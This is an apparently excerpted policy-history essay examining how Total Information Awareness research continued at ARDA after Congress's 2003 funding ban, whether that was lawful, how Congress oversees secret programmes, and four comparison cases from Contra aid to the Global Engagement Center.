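The researchers had discussed the loss publicly two years before Harris did. Sniffen (2004), in *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns*, quoted Teresa Lunt, who had led the "privacy appliance" project at the Palo Alto Research Center. ARDA's data-mining research was so similar to some of Poindexter's that Lunt offered to adapt her software for it, but ARDA was not interested. Lunt said its staff had made clear that they "don't want to get into any area Congress doesn't want to fund".

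This was a strange reason to give, because Congress had also stopped funding the prototype and Genoa II at DARPA, and ARDA took over both. The wording of the law may explain it. Section 8131 made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools", and a cautious official could have concluded that the exception did not cover privacy research. If so, a ban that Congress passed out of concern for privacy discouraged research on how to protect it.

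Another privacy project ended at the same time. Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had written software to hide patients' names in Bio-ALIRT, which scanned health records for early signs of a biological attack. Bio-ALIRT was one of the few projects the conferees let DARPA keep, but Sweeney's part lost its funding. She presented her work to officials from agencies that might have continued it, and they offered "zero dollars". DARPA had paid for the software but not for a public field test, so nobody was using it.

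According to CSO's *The Short Life, Public Execution and (Secret) Resurrection of Total Information Awareness* (2004), Poindexter confirmed at a conference in April 2004 that parts of TIA had moved into the classified annex and that the privacy research had been cancelled. He complained that the work could no longer be discussed publicly. Poindexter had an obvious interest in showing that the cut had backfired, but the Palo Alto centre had publicly acknowledged that its contract was over.

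Harris came to see the loss of the privacy research as the main result of the closure. In an interview with WNYC Studios about his book on TIA, he said that the NSA had divided the programme into classified pieces and thrown away only the privacy research. He told TIME, in *How America Became a Surveillance State*, that nobody had since replicated the idea of encrypting the identities of the people in the data. In an essay that appears in Wittes (2011), *Mea Culpa*, he wrote that officials said privacy protection would cost too much, slow down analysis and prove impractical when results were needed at once. Harris doubted these reasons and thought that the officials had stopped believing anyone could stay anonymous.

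This view is broadly right that closing TIA got rid of the safeguards and kept the tools, but the safeguards were still only research. The main contracts for TIA's architecture had not required any privacy work, so the prototype ARDA received probably had few protections to remove. ARDA may also have been paying for its own privacy research, but it refused to tell Sniffen whether it was.

Even if Congress had left TIA alone and the research had succeeded, an intelligence agency adopting its tools might still have left out the privacy appliance. Gorman (2008), in the *Wall Street Journal* investigation *NSA's Domestic Spying Grows As Agency Sweeps Up Data*, reported that the NSA's data-sifting also lacked privacy controls the agency had developed in the 1990s for an earlier system. The NSA went without those controls even though Congress had not cut off the earlier system.

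The transfer removed a public setting in which outsiders could ask about the safeguards. DARPA had described the privacy appliance in an open report to Congress, and reporters could ask Lunt how it worked. Sniffen reported that after the move, even Senator Wyden, who had led the campaign against TIA, was unsure what research was going on and what protections it had.

### Was TIA "thriving" at the NSA?

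In August 2012 Harris made a much larger claim in a *New York Times* article, which Equipo Nizkor reprinted as *Giving In to the Surveillance State* (2012). He wrote that TIA's legacy was "quietly thriving" at the NSA, and that the agency had adopted many of Poindexter's ideas, except for two: software to make data anonymous, and audit logs to show whether innocent Americans' communications were being caught up in the search. MPR News' *The rise of the surveillance state* (2012) repeated part of the argument the following month.

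There is good evidence that the NSA was doing something similar to what Poindexter had proposed. Current and former intelligence officials told Gorman that by 2008 the agency was analysing huge volumes of records on Americans' e-mails, internet searches, bank transfers, credit-card purchases, travel and phone calls. Two current officials said its programmes together now largely mirrored TIA. Kit Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected to treating separate programmes as one "mythical 'big brother' program" and said each had its own legal authority and oversight.

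The dates suggest that most of the NSA's system did not come from TIA, despite their similarities. President Bush signed the order authorising the NSA's domestic surveillance on 4 October 2001, eleven days before Poindexter presented TIA to DARPA's director. Other parts were older. The Treasury gave the NSA access to its database of financial transactions in about 1993, and the FBI's system for tracking internet traffic also dated from the 1990s. Harris wrote in his 2012 article that the NSA had already been pursuing its own version of TIA without Poindexter's knowledge.

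TIA's methods and the NSA's overlapped only in part. TIA's searches were supposed to start from a red team's pattern. Two former officials told Gorman that the NSA's searches began with a lead, such as someone's phone number, and spread to that person's contacts and then to their contacts. But other officials said the agency also looked for suspicious patterns, such as five unrelated people who kept taking the same flights, which is much closer to Poindexter's idea.

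Some TIA software may have ended up in the NSA's surveillance system. Gorman's sources said that part of the work had gone to the NSA to strengthen its other data-sifting efforts, but they did not identify any particular tool. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told Harris that the NSA could plausibly use tools like those TIA had developed, though he did not know whether it was using RDEC for domestic surveillance. National Journal noted that the documents on Basketball and Topsail show no such use. The tools had also crashed in the NSA's earlier trials.

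Some later writers have gone further than Harris. Scientific American's *U.S. Never Really Ended Creepy "Total Information Awareness" Program* quotes an interviewee who suspected that newer surveillance programmes continued TIA and could not "get anyone to deny that there's a common thread". The lack of a denial is very weak evidence, because the NSA would have declined to comment whether or not the suspicion was correct. When National Journal asked about the TIA projects that had gone to ARDA, an NSA spokesman replied that the agency could "neither confirm nor deny" them.

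The two efforts also differed greatly in scale. One official estimated that the NSA's data-sifting cost more than $1 billion. Poindexter's whole office had a budget of $137.5 million in its last full year, and ARDA took over only some of its projects. The NSA would very probably have built a large system for analysing Americans' records even if TIA had never existed. TIA's traceable legacy is more modest. ARDA kept the prototype going for at least about a year and Genoa II for a little over two, and in mid-2006 intelligence analysts were still using the network that Poindexter had set up.

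## Whether the continuation was lawful, and who could check it

Harris's February 2006 National Journal article, which revealed the names Basketball and Topsail, opened with the charge that lawmakers had stopped TIA "in name only". On that reading, Congress ended the programme and intelligence officials defied it. Another reading is that Congress closed the public programme and knowingly paid for a secret one. The work went on in either case, so the contracts and e-mails cannot show which reading is right. The answer depends on the exception in section 8131 and on what Congress meant it to fund.

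### Defiance or permission

The successor clause supports the first reading. Basketball continued the TIA prototype, so it was a successor in any ordinary sense. Without the exception, ARDA would have broken the law as soon as it committed money to the project.

On the day the Senate passed the bill, people close to the negotiations said the continuation was intended. A senior Senate aide told the Associated Press that the negotiators had moved some of the software to other government offices. Sniffen (2003), in *House, Senate agree on closing TIA*, reported that this included research on tools for connecting intelligence scattered among different agencies, which is close to DARPA's description of Genoa II. The ACLU's press release celebrating the vote, *Congress Dismantles Total Information Awareness Spy Program*, mentioned that the bill also authorised "a separate, classified program".

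In July 2003, Senator Inouye backed the Senate's ban on all TIA research, the toughest version proposed, with the tacit approval of Ted Stevens, the Appropriations Committee's Republican chairman, according to CBS News' *Senate Targets DoD Spy Program*. In September, Inouye announced that the conferees had agreed to let the classified effort continue, so intelligence officials could hardly have been defying him by continuing it.

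People who had seen the annex reportedly said it preserved funding for TIA's component technologies if they moved to other agencies. Schneier (2006), in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, reproduced this account from Technology Review, which credited National Journal. A later law, the intelligence authorisation act passed that autumn, also approved further research on the kind of data mining Poindexter had envisioned, according to Data Privacy Lab's copy of a 2004 news report, *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed*.

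Steven Aftergood, the editor of Secrecy News, told Sniffen that "the whole congressional action" looked like a "shell game". He was accusing Congress of moving the programme while claiming to have ended it, which is the second reading, though people sometimes quote "shell game" in support of the first.

The second reading is much stronger. On the public evidence, Basketball and Topsail were authorised continuations of TIA, and nobody has shown that ARDA funded work outside the exception. National Journal was right that much of the work had survived, but its phrase "in name only" suggests that Congress was defied, which its evidence did not establish.

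### What the annex could still change

The annex is still secret, and its contents could change part of this conclusion, because section 8131 exempted only the programme described in the annex. If the annex described software for sharing notes among analysts but did not mention an early-warning prototype, Topsail might have been legal and Basketball illegal, although both fit the public phrase about processing, analysis and collaboration. The Bush administration regarded the annex as advice, so it could have funded Basketball anyway and believed it was obeying the law.

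Whether the continuation was lawful also depends on the source of the money. Harris found that funding often continued under the same contracts, which is not a violation in itself, since a new sponsor can pay for work under an old contract. But if officials had committed leftover DARPA money to Basketball after the law took effect, they would probably have broken the ban, because the exception was for a programme funded from the intelligence budget. The public documents do not show which accounts the payments came from.

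Even less is known about whether agencies deployed the tools only abroad or only against non-citizens, as the law required. By 2006, analysts from several agencies were running searches on the old test network, which may have counted as deployment. No agency has published a list of the data they searched.

Robert Popp, from Poindexter's old office, told Harris only that the NSA had not used TIA tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of TIA's own research. Harris said in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* that it was uncertain whether the agency had used them outside that research, and it still is. There is no public evidence that an agency broke the limits or that anyone checked. The public law no longer contained these limits once the 2004 money had run out.

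### Who in Congress knew

The conferees and the staff who wrote the annex must have known, at least in outline, what they were funding. The other members had only the public text unless they read the annex. Members who read only section 8131 would have learned that a secret programme existed and its broad purpose, but not which TIA projects it included or which agency would run it. The House approved the bill by 407 votes to 15, and the Senate approved it unanimously the next day.

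Wyden knew about the exception. CBS News reported that he released the conferees' statement on TIA to the press. He also defended the exception in interviews, telling Government Executive that limiting the tools to foreign intelligence meant law-abiding Americans would not be spied on at home. But he seems to have had a mistaken or incomplete idea of what had survived. In The New York Times' *Congress Shuts Pentagon Unit Over Privacy* (2003), he described the surviving programmes as mainly training initiatives, such as war-gaming software that helped agencies analyse evidence and communicate. That description fits some of the projects DARPA kept, but it poorly describes a prototype meant to give early warning of terrorist attacks.

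Six months later Wyden wanted a law that would force the administration to describe all its data-mining research to Congress. His spokesman, Chris Fitzgerald, complained that Congress was not learning enough about who was doing the research, where it was heading or how Americans' civil liberties would be protected, according to LinuxSecurity's *Privacy projects die quietly as government pushes ahead with data gathering research*.

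It is fair to say that Congress authorised the continuation, because it passed the law that allowed it, but Congress as a whole may not have known what it was authorising.

### The hearing of February 2006

Wyden got his chance to ask in public on 2 February 2006, three weeks before Harris published the new names. By then he sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which was holding its annual open hearing on threats to the United States. Several senators wanted to talk instead about the NSA's warrantless interception of calls and e-mails inside the country, which the press had revealed in December.

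In the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript, *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2007), Wyden began with the eavesdropping, asking what the NSA did with information about an American who turned out not to be a threat. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, replied that the agency's programmes were under the strictest possible oversight. Wyden said this amounted to "Trust us", and that Congress had no way to verify it. He added that there were virtually no rules on data mining.

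Wyden then asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies when TIA closed. Negroponte said he did not know. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, said he had no knowledge of it. Wyden asked the rest of the panel, and General Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy, replied, "Senator, I'd like to answer you in closed session." Wyden said he would ask again in the closed session, which was planned for 2:30 that afternoon. No account of Hayden's answer has become public.

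Hayden was well placed to know, because he was director of the NSA, which hosted ARDA, when ARDA took over the projects. Harris told Democracy Now! that he presumed Hayden answered yes in the closed session. That is a reasonable guess, but Hayden's public reply is weak evidence for it. If officials publicly deny one secret project, their silence about the next looks like an admission, so Hayden had a reason not to answer in public whatever the truth was.

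Negroponte's reply looks odder in hindsight, because ARDA was about to move into his office. But he had been in the job for only nine months, and the projects were tiny compared with everything else he supervised, so he may not have known where they came from.

The exchange shows that Wyden, a senator on the committee that oversees intelligence, could not get a public answer about whether a programme he had helped to close was still running. It does not prove that he didn't know the answer. The Associated Press had reported the transfers two years earlier. If Wyden had since learned the details in secret, he could not have announced them himself, and persuading an official to confirm them at an open hearing was one of the few ways to make them public.

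### What different members can see

The intelligence committees write the bills that authorise secret programmes, and the appropriations committees provide the money. Each set of committees produces its own classified annex. In a report on one authorisation bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee said that its annex goes to the appropriations committees of both houses and to the President, and that any senator may read it under the Senate's rules for secret material.

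The right to read an annex is less useful than it sounds, because a senator first has to suspect that it contains something worth reading and cannot discuss it in public afterwards. The annex to the 2004 defence act also came from the appropriators, so membership of the Intelligence Committee would not have given Wyden a role in writing it.

The appropriators could also override the intelligence committees. Aftergood (2007), in *Intelligence Oversight Deflected by Appropriators*, reported that Christopher Bond, the Intelligence Committee's senior Republican, complained that appropriators had undone all four major oversight measures in the committee's bill that year. Senators proposed giving the committee power over the funding.

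The executive branch can also restrict who hears about a programme. At the 2006 hearing, Jay Rockefeller, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, said that every member received operational details of the NSA's collection against overseas targets. But the White House had allowed only him and the chairman to be told about the warrantless eavesdropping, leaving out the other 13 members. Carl Levin, one of the 13, asked Hayden how many people's communications the NSA had intercepted. Hayden said he knew the number but was not free to share it with the rest of the committee, even in closed session.

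The White House relented in May 2006, when it needed the committee's approval for Hayden to become head of the CIA. According to Democracy Now!'s *Confirmation Hearing Opens for CIA Nominee*, the full intelligence committees received their first briefing on the eavesdropping the day before his confirmation hearing began. There is no evidence that the White House restricted information about Basketball in the same way. But the episode shows that the whole committee may not know about a programme, even though the law requires agencies to keep it informed.

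Members outside these committees can be denied information even when their work relates to the programme. At another U.S. Senate hearing from the same Congress, a member of a committee that oversees the FBI said the committee could not evaluate the eavesdropping because nobody had briefed it on the results. The public sees even less. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* notes that lawsuits to force the release of intelligence spending figures had failed.

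### How a funding ban is enforced

The main law behind a funding ban is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal officials to commit or spend more than the amount available in an appropriation. When Congress prohibits a use of money, the amount available for that use is zero, so spending even a dollar on it violates the Act.

An agency that breaks the act must report the violation to the President and Congress and send a copy to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The weakness is that the agency reports on itself, so if its lawyers believe an exception covers the spending, they will see no violation to report.

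Members and committees of Congress can ask GAO for a legal opinion. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, described the process to a House subcommittee. GAO's lawyers ask the agency for the facts and for its view of the law, apply the law as written, and publish their opinion. They leave it to the courts to decide whether a law is constitutional.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, can investigate without waiting for the agency to admit anything. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate in January 2003 that he had approached the Pentagon's inspector general about TIA the previous November. The resulting report came out after the programme had left DARPA and did not settle whether ARDA's work fell within the exception.

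### The ban on dealings with China

A 2011 dispute shows how these rules apply to a ban when nobody contests the facts. Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds science agencies, had added a clause on China to that year's spending law. The clause, which took effect on 15 April, barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using the law's funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China unless a later law specifically authorised it.

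Three weeks later the office's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister at a conference on innovation policy in Washington. The office gave a dinner for Chinese officials on 8 May, and Holdren spoke at a larger round of US-China talks on 9 and 10 May. Wolf wrote to GAO on 11 May.

The office told GAO what it had done and that this had cost about $3,500, including the dinner and the time of nine employees. GAO concluded on 11 October that the office had broken the ban and therefore the Antideficiency Act, which applies however small the amount.

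The office argued that the ban was unconstitutional when applied to the meetings, without denying that it covered them. Three weeks before GAO ruled, the Justice Department's *Unconstitutional Restrictions on Activities of the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) set out this argument in full. According to the opinion, the Constitution gives the President alone the power to conduct diplomacy, which includes choosing who speaks for the country, when and about what. Congress may withhold money or attach conditions to it, but may not use those conditions to control a power it could not control directly. It concluded that, because the President had chosen the science office as his agent in talks with China, executive agencies could disregard the ban as it applied to those talks.

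GAO replied that a law passed by Congress and signed by the President should be strongly presumed constitutional, and that no court had ruled otherwise. Neither side could overrule the other. That November, the chairman of a U.S. House (2011) hearing said that Holdren's office had filed the required report. SpaceNews reported that Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", but the department had already advised that Holdren's office was free to take part.

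Congress still controlled the office's future funding. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Chastise, Cut OSTP Because of China Dealings*, House appropriators proposed cutting its budget from about $6.6 million to $3 million and complained that the White House had not objected to the ban while Congress was considering it. The proposed cut probably mattered more than the legal finding, which came five months after the meetings and could not undo them.

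The diplomatic argument would not apply neatly to TIA. Paying a contractor to write software is very different from negotiating with a foreign government, and the Justice Department accepted that Congress can normally decline to fund things. But presidents also claim special authority over military secrets. When Bush signed the 2004 defence act, he objected to two sections that required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees before starting certain new programmes, including "special access" programmes, which have extra restrictions on who may know about them. He wrote that he might have to act without such notice, especially in wartime, to protect extraordinarily sensitive information. A President who took that view could start a secret programme before telling the committees that fund it.

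### Why these checks rarely reach a secret programme

Wolf could act within a day because the meetings were public and he had written the ban himself. Questioning Basketball's legality in 2004 would have been much harder because few people knew the name. A member of Congress would first have had to discover that the programme existed.

GAO would then have asked the agency for the facts. GAO has more standing than National Journal, which the NSA refused to answer in 2006, and its staff can hold security clearances. But it would still have depended on the agency's account of a secret project, and it would have needed the annex to decide whether the project fell within the exception. Even with the facts and the annex, GAO could not have published its reasons for a conclusion that rested on a secret text.

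Self-reporting would have been no more useful, because ARDA's lawyers could cite the exception and, if the annex did not quite cover the work, the President's statement that the annex was only advisory. An inspector general with the right clearances could have compared the contracts with the annex, but none is known to have published such a comparison.

The only remaining check was the congressional committees with access to the annex. They could have called in officials, read the contracts and cut the next year's funding without making anything public. But the appropriators had approved the exception themselves and had little reason to treat its use as a violation. Wyden, who did have a reason to look for a violation, was still asking in February 2006 where the projects had gone.

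## Four other programmes that Congress cut off

TIA may be a poor guide to what usually happens when Congress cuts off a programme, because the clause that ended its funding also authorised a secret programme to take over some of the work. Four other American programmes lost some or all of their money, or their legal authority, between 1984 and 2024 and left enough public records to show what happened next. Two concerned security: military aid to rebels in Nicaragua, and a computer system for screening airline passengers. The other two were civilian offices, one that assessed new technology for Congress and one that countered foreign propaganda.

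### Aid to the Contras

The Contras were rebels who fought the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua in the 1980s. President Reagan approved covert support for them in December 1981. Over the next five years Congress passed several limits on that support, called the Boland Amendments after Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. A legal memorandum from the files of Reagan's White House counsel, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction*, gives the wording of each.

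The first Boland Amendment, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from supporting armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or of provoking fighting between Nicaragua and Honduras. Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, had proposed banning support for any military activity in or against Nicaragua. The administration backed Boland's narrower version, which made the legality of aid to the Contras depend on the government's purpose in giving it. Reagan later said the aim was only to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador, although a State Department official admitted to senators that the Contras themselves wanted to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. A visiting congressman quoted John Negroponte, then ambassador to Honduras, as calling the amendment "a legal triviality". Wyden questioned Negroponte about TIA in 2006.

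For fiscal 1984 Congress dropped the test of purpose and capped support at $24 million. The administration wanted another $21 million. According to *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the later congressional investigation, that request was in doubt by the spring of 1984 after an uproar over the mining of Nicaraguan harbours.

In October 1984 Congress cut off military aid completely. Section 8066(a) of the defence appropriations act for fiscal 1985 applied to the CIA, the Pentagon and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities". It barred them from spending any of their funds with the purpose or effect of supporting, "directly or indirectly", military operations in Nicaragua by any group or individual. Unlike the TIA ban, section 8066 made no exception for a secret programme. Aid could resume after February 1985 only if the President justified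 it in a report and Congress passed a resolution approving it. Boland told the House that the ban covered salaries, and even equipment that an agency had got for free.

At first the CIA obeyed. Its headquarters ordered field officers to "cease and desist" from anything that might count as support for the Contras and to contact them only to collect intelligence.

The work passed to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the President. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, helped to organise supplies through a private network that included Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general. The money came from sources that Congress did not control. The White House memorandum lists meetings about Saudi Arabia in May 1984 and February 1985, a contribution by Brunei in the spring of 1986, and photo sessions and briefings for private donors. Reagan's officials announced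 in November 1986 that part of the proceeds from secret arms sales to Iran had also funded the work, according to Walsh (1993), *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters*.

Officials could argue that this was legal because the ban restricted the funds of American agencies, not Saudi money, and did not name the NSC staff. In September 1985 the Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel that advised the President on the legality of intelligence work, told Poindexter that section 8066 did not apply to the staff because their role was to coordinate operations rather than carry them out. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it did apply, since an executive order made the NSC the highest body responsible for foreign intelligence. The Pentagon also paid North's salary, so if he spent a week arranging the delivery of a shipment bought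 with Saudi money, the Pentagon had paid for a week's work on behalf of the Contras. The board accepted that the ban might have covered North for this reason.

The Justice Department's reading fits the wording better, because Congress had barred even indirect support by any entity involved in intelligence. The officials who arranged the support were evading the ban, and they hid the support from Congress rather than defend it. Lawrence Walsh, the Independent Counsel who led the criminal investigation, concluded that senior officials had violated laws and executive orders.

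Some aid in the same period was lawful. In August 1985 Congress provided $27 million for food, clothing, medicine and other "humanitarian" help, and barred the CIA and the Pentagon from administering it. Boland called the humanitarian label a "fig leaf". That December Congress allowed intelligence agencies to give the Contras communications equipment and advice, eventually worth $13 million, on terms set out in a classified annex.

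This second arrangement closely resembles the exception in the TIA law, and the people who oversaw it disagreed about what it allowed. On the day it became law, Lee Hamilton, Boland's successor as committee chairman, wrote to the CIA's director that the agency could not advise the Contras on supplying military operations. The next day David Durenberger, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Hamilton that general advice on logistics was permissible. The CIA's lawyers relied on Durenberger's view, while its inspector general cited Hamilton's and questioned whether the agency's help was proper. Between April and September 1986 the CIA gave private suppliers information for supply drops on ten occasions. The two chairmen disagreed even though both had access to the secret text, so publishing the annex to the 2004 defence act might not settle whether its exception covered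 Basketball.

In October 1986, before the secret operation came to light, Congress changed its mind and approved $100 million in aid to the Contras, most of it available for military purposes. The press and investigators exposed the supply network and the Iran arms sales that autumn, and Poindexter lost his post as national security adviser on 25 November. He had been deputy adviser when the ban took effect, and as adviser he had supervised North since December 1985. According to the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, he deleted 5,012 computer messages in the last days of November, but investigators recovered many from backup tapes.

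In April 1990 a jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies: conspiring to obstruct official inquiries, two counts of obstructing Congress and two of lying to it. None was for spending that Congress had prohibited. The prosecutors had dropped a broader conspiracy charge about supplying the Contras, largely to avoid disputes over classified information. Poindexter never served his six-month sentence. The Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* records that an appeals court reversed the convictions in November 1991 because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

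The Independent Counsel charged 14 people. Juries convicted four and seven pleaded guilty. One case was dismissed because the administration would not declassify information the judge considered necessary for the defence, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned the last two defendants before trial. Officials who continue a banned programme can therefore face prosecution, but secrecy can still protect them after the programme becomes public.

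### CAPPS II and Secure Flight

In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was developing a second Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System, or CAPPS II. Airlines already ran the first version, which used reservation details to pick out passengers for extra checks, and they also compared passengers' names with government watch lists. CAPPS II would have moved the screening to the government and used public and private databases to confirm each passenger's identity and assign them a risk level. Like TIA, it raised the worry that a computer would search private records and wrongly flag many innocent people.

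Congress restricted CAPPS II without ending it. EPIC's *Provision of Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act* reproduces the clause, section 519 of the act for fiscal 2004. TSA could not commit money to deploying the system "on other than a test basis" until GAO reported that it met eight conditions. For example, passengers had to be able to appeal, and the databases' error rate had to be low enough to avoid a large number of mistaken matches. TSA could keep developing and testing CAPPS II, but it could not use passenger information from the tests to delay anyone or stop them from boarding.

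The Department of Homeland Security cancelled CAPPS II in August 2004. Washington Technology's *GAO unsure of Secure Flight screening program* (2005) attributed the decision to delays and concerns about the system's effectiveness and privacy protections. TSA announced a replacement called Secure Flight, which it developed from a modified version of CAPPS II, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005).

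Section 519 had named only CAPPS II and had no successor clause, so the new name arguably put the system outside the restriction. There is no public evidence that the department chose the name for that reason, and Congress closed the gap within two months. Section 522 of *108th Congress Public Law 334*, which became law on 18 October 2004, covered CAPPS II, Secure Flight and "other follow on/successor programs" anywhere in the department. It raised the number of conditions to ten and required TSA to cooperate fully with GAO. It also barred TSA from using the money to develop or test algorithms that assigned risk to passengers who were not on a government watch list, a restriction on method that TSA could not avoid by renaming the programme.

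By March 2005 TSA had met only one of the conditions, by setting up an internal oversight board, but it still planned to start using Secure Flight that August. GAO did not consider the system ready for initial operations until January 2009.

On 24 September 2008 the department certified that Secure Flight met all ten of Congress's conditions. GAO checked the evidence, and its *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that TSA had generally not achieved five of them as of early January 2009. After TSA did more work and supplied more documents, GAO accepted nine by April. GAO (2010) accepted the last, on the programme's cost and schedule estimates, a year later. No auditor is known to have made a similar check on TIA's tools.

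The 2004 restriction applied only to money from that act and earlier ones, but Congress passed later laws that required GAO to continue its review until TSA had met every condition. By contrast, Congress let the public limits on TIA's tools lapse.

Secure Flight was well funded throughout. By April 2010 TSA had received $358 million for it since fiscal 2004, and the agency expected to spend $1.36 billion over the programme's life, through fiscal 2020. The system that GAO approved was narrower than CAPPS II. It compared passengers' details with watch lists, and TSA kept it separate from the airlines' older system for picking out passengers. Congress had ordered the government to take over watch-list matching in a 2004 law, after the 9/11 Commission recommended it.

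Secure Flight was therefore an authorised continuation, as TIA's prototype appears to have been from the public evidence. But Congress wrote Secure Flight's new name into law, and GAO's account of its remaining problems was public. The conditions also required safeguards before deployment. TSA could not put Secure Flight into use until it had a working process for passengers to correct mistakes, whereas ARDA could take over TIA's search tools without the privacy research.

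### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did work that was closer to AI evaluation than that of the other programmes here. Congress set it up in 1972 so that members would not have to rely on the executive branch's experts to understand new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other products over the office's lifetime. OTA usually laid out the options without recommending one.

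It was a small agency. *On the Edge* (1995), a report by the American Institute of Physics, gave its fiscal 1995 budget as $21.97 million and its staff as 190. The Congressional Research Service gives the budget as $21.3 million, after a $0.7 million cut during the year. Congress capped the agency at 143 employees, so the figure of 190 probably includes contractors.

In 1995 Congress was trying to shrink the government, and OTA was easy to cut. Critics had complained for years that its reports came too late to affect votes. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, especially after it doubted that Reagan's proposed missile shield would work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, praised OTA's staff but argued that other agencies "can do the same thing as OTA".

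The House at first tried to close the office but preserve its work. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from an association that lobbies for social science, reported that the House had voted to give the Congressional Research Service $15 million to take over OTA's functions. The Research Service's history states that this amendment failed, but quotes a Senate committee report from the time confirming that the House adopted it. The Senate committee feared that the merger would damage the Research Service, and the final bill omitted the merger. An attempt in the Senate to keep OTA open failed by 54 votes to 45. Daniel Inouye, who announced the compromise on TIA eight years later, defended OTA, telling the Senate that GAO was an organisation of "auditors and accountants, not scientists".

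The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*. The closure law, *104th Congress Public Law 53*, provided $3,615,000 for an "orderly closure" and allowed up to 17 employees to stay on to carry it out. Staff who lost their jobs could receive up to 60 days' further pay while they looked for work. The Architect of the Capitol, who manages Congress's buildings, took charge of OTA's records, computers and library and had to propose which congressional agencies should receive them.

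Congress did not repeal the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office today by funding it and appointing a new board. Congress also did not prohibit anyone from doing the same work, so another agency could legally have taken over at once.

For several years, hardly anyone did this work for Congress. Congress asked the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, for more studies, but its use of them soon fell back to the old level. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that outside work was a poor substitute because the Academies tended to tell Congress what to do, and university research seldom arrived when a vote was near or in a form that busy staff could use. Members might also suspect an outside author of having a hidden agenda.

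GAO eventually took on part of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial, and in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, GAO published a technology assessment on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. Congress provided $2.5 million for such assessments in fiscal 2008, when Senate appropriators wanted to make the work permanent. In 2019 GAO created a science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140.

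GAO replaced OTA openly, but late and on a much smaller scale. It published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, whereas OTA had produced more than 30 products a year, though many were shorter than a full assessment. GAO's assessments were also harder to request. A single committee chair could ask OTA for a study, but in 2004 Senate appropriators told GAO to do only assessments supported by the leaders of both houses.

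Some members of Congress still want OTA back. The House included $6 million for it in a 2019 bill, but the final law provided nothing. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats supported another request for $6 million, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

### The Global Engagement Center

President Obama ordered the State Department to set up the Global Engagement Center in March 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda abroad. That December Congress wrote the centre into law and expanded its mission to include countering propaganda and disinformation from foreign governments. In a 2022 inspection, the department's inspector general found the centre "generally effective" at supporting other agencies' programmes, but said it depended too much on contractors and had to compete with better-funded efforts elsewhere in the government.

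The centre gave much of its money as grants to outside organisations. Critics in Congress and in several lawsuits alleged that some of these organisations had helped to suppress Americans' lawful speech online. The centre's supporters rejected this. In a September 2025 letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025), senators called the claim that the centre had tried to censor conservatives a "baseless conspiracy theory".

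The Global Engagement Center's legal authority was due to expire on 23 December 2024, so its opponents only had to block an extension, not pass a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024) describes the failed attempts to extend it. One proposal would have extended the centre through fiscal 2031 and barred it from funding groups that engaged in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship. Congress left this proposal out of the annual defence bill. On 17 December Tom Cole, a Republican from Oklahoma, introduced a temporary spending bill with a one-year extension, but the House did not take it up. The bill that Congress passed four days later contained no extension.

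The State Department closed the centre and openly prepared to move its staff, resources and activities to other offices. The Congressional Research Service described the plan to members of Congress three days after the deadline and suggested that they might want to keep overseeing the work. A new office called Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference, or R/FIMI, took over some of that work. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described R/FIMI as the centre's successor.

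R/FIMI lasted less than four months. Marco Rubio, Secretary of State in the new Trump administration, announced its closure on 16 April 2025. He said that it had "silenced and censored the voices of Americans" and cost more than $50 million a year (The Express Tribune, 2025). Democrats replied that the closure left Russia and China unopposed, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Hannah Nightingale of the Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported that the department had placed all 30 full-time staff on leave and abolished 50 positions. Those numbers came from Mike Benz, who runs the Foundation for Freedom Online.

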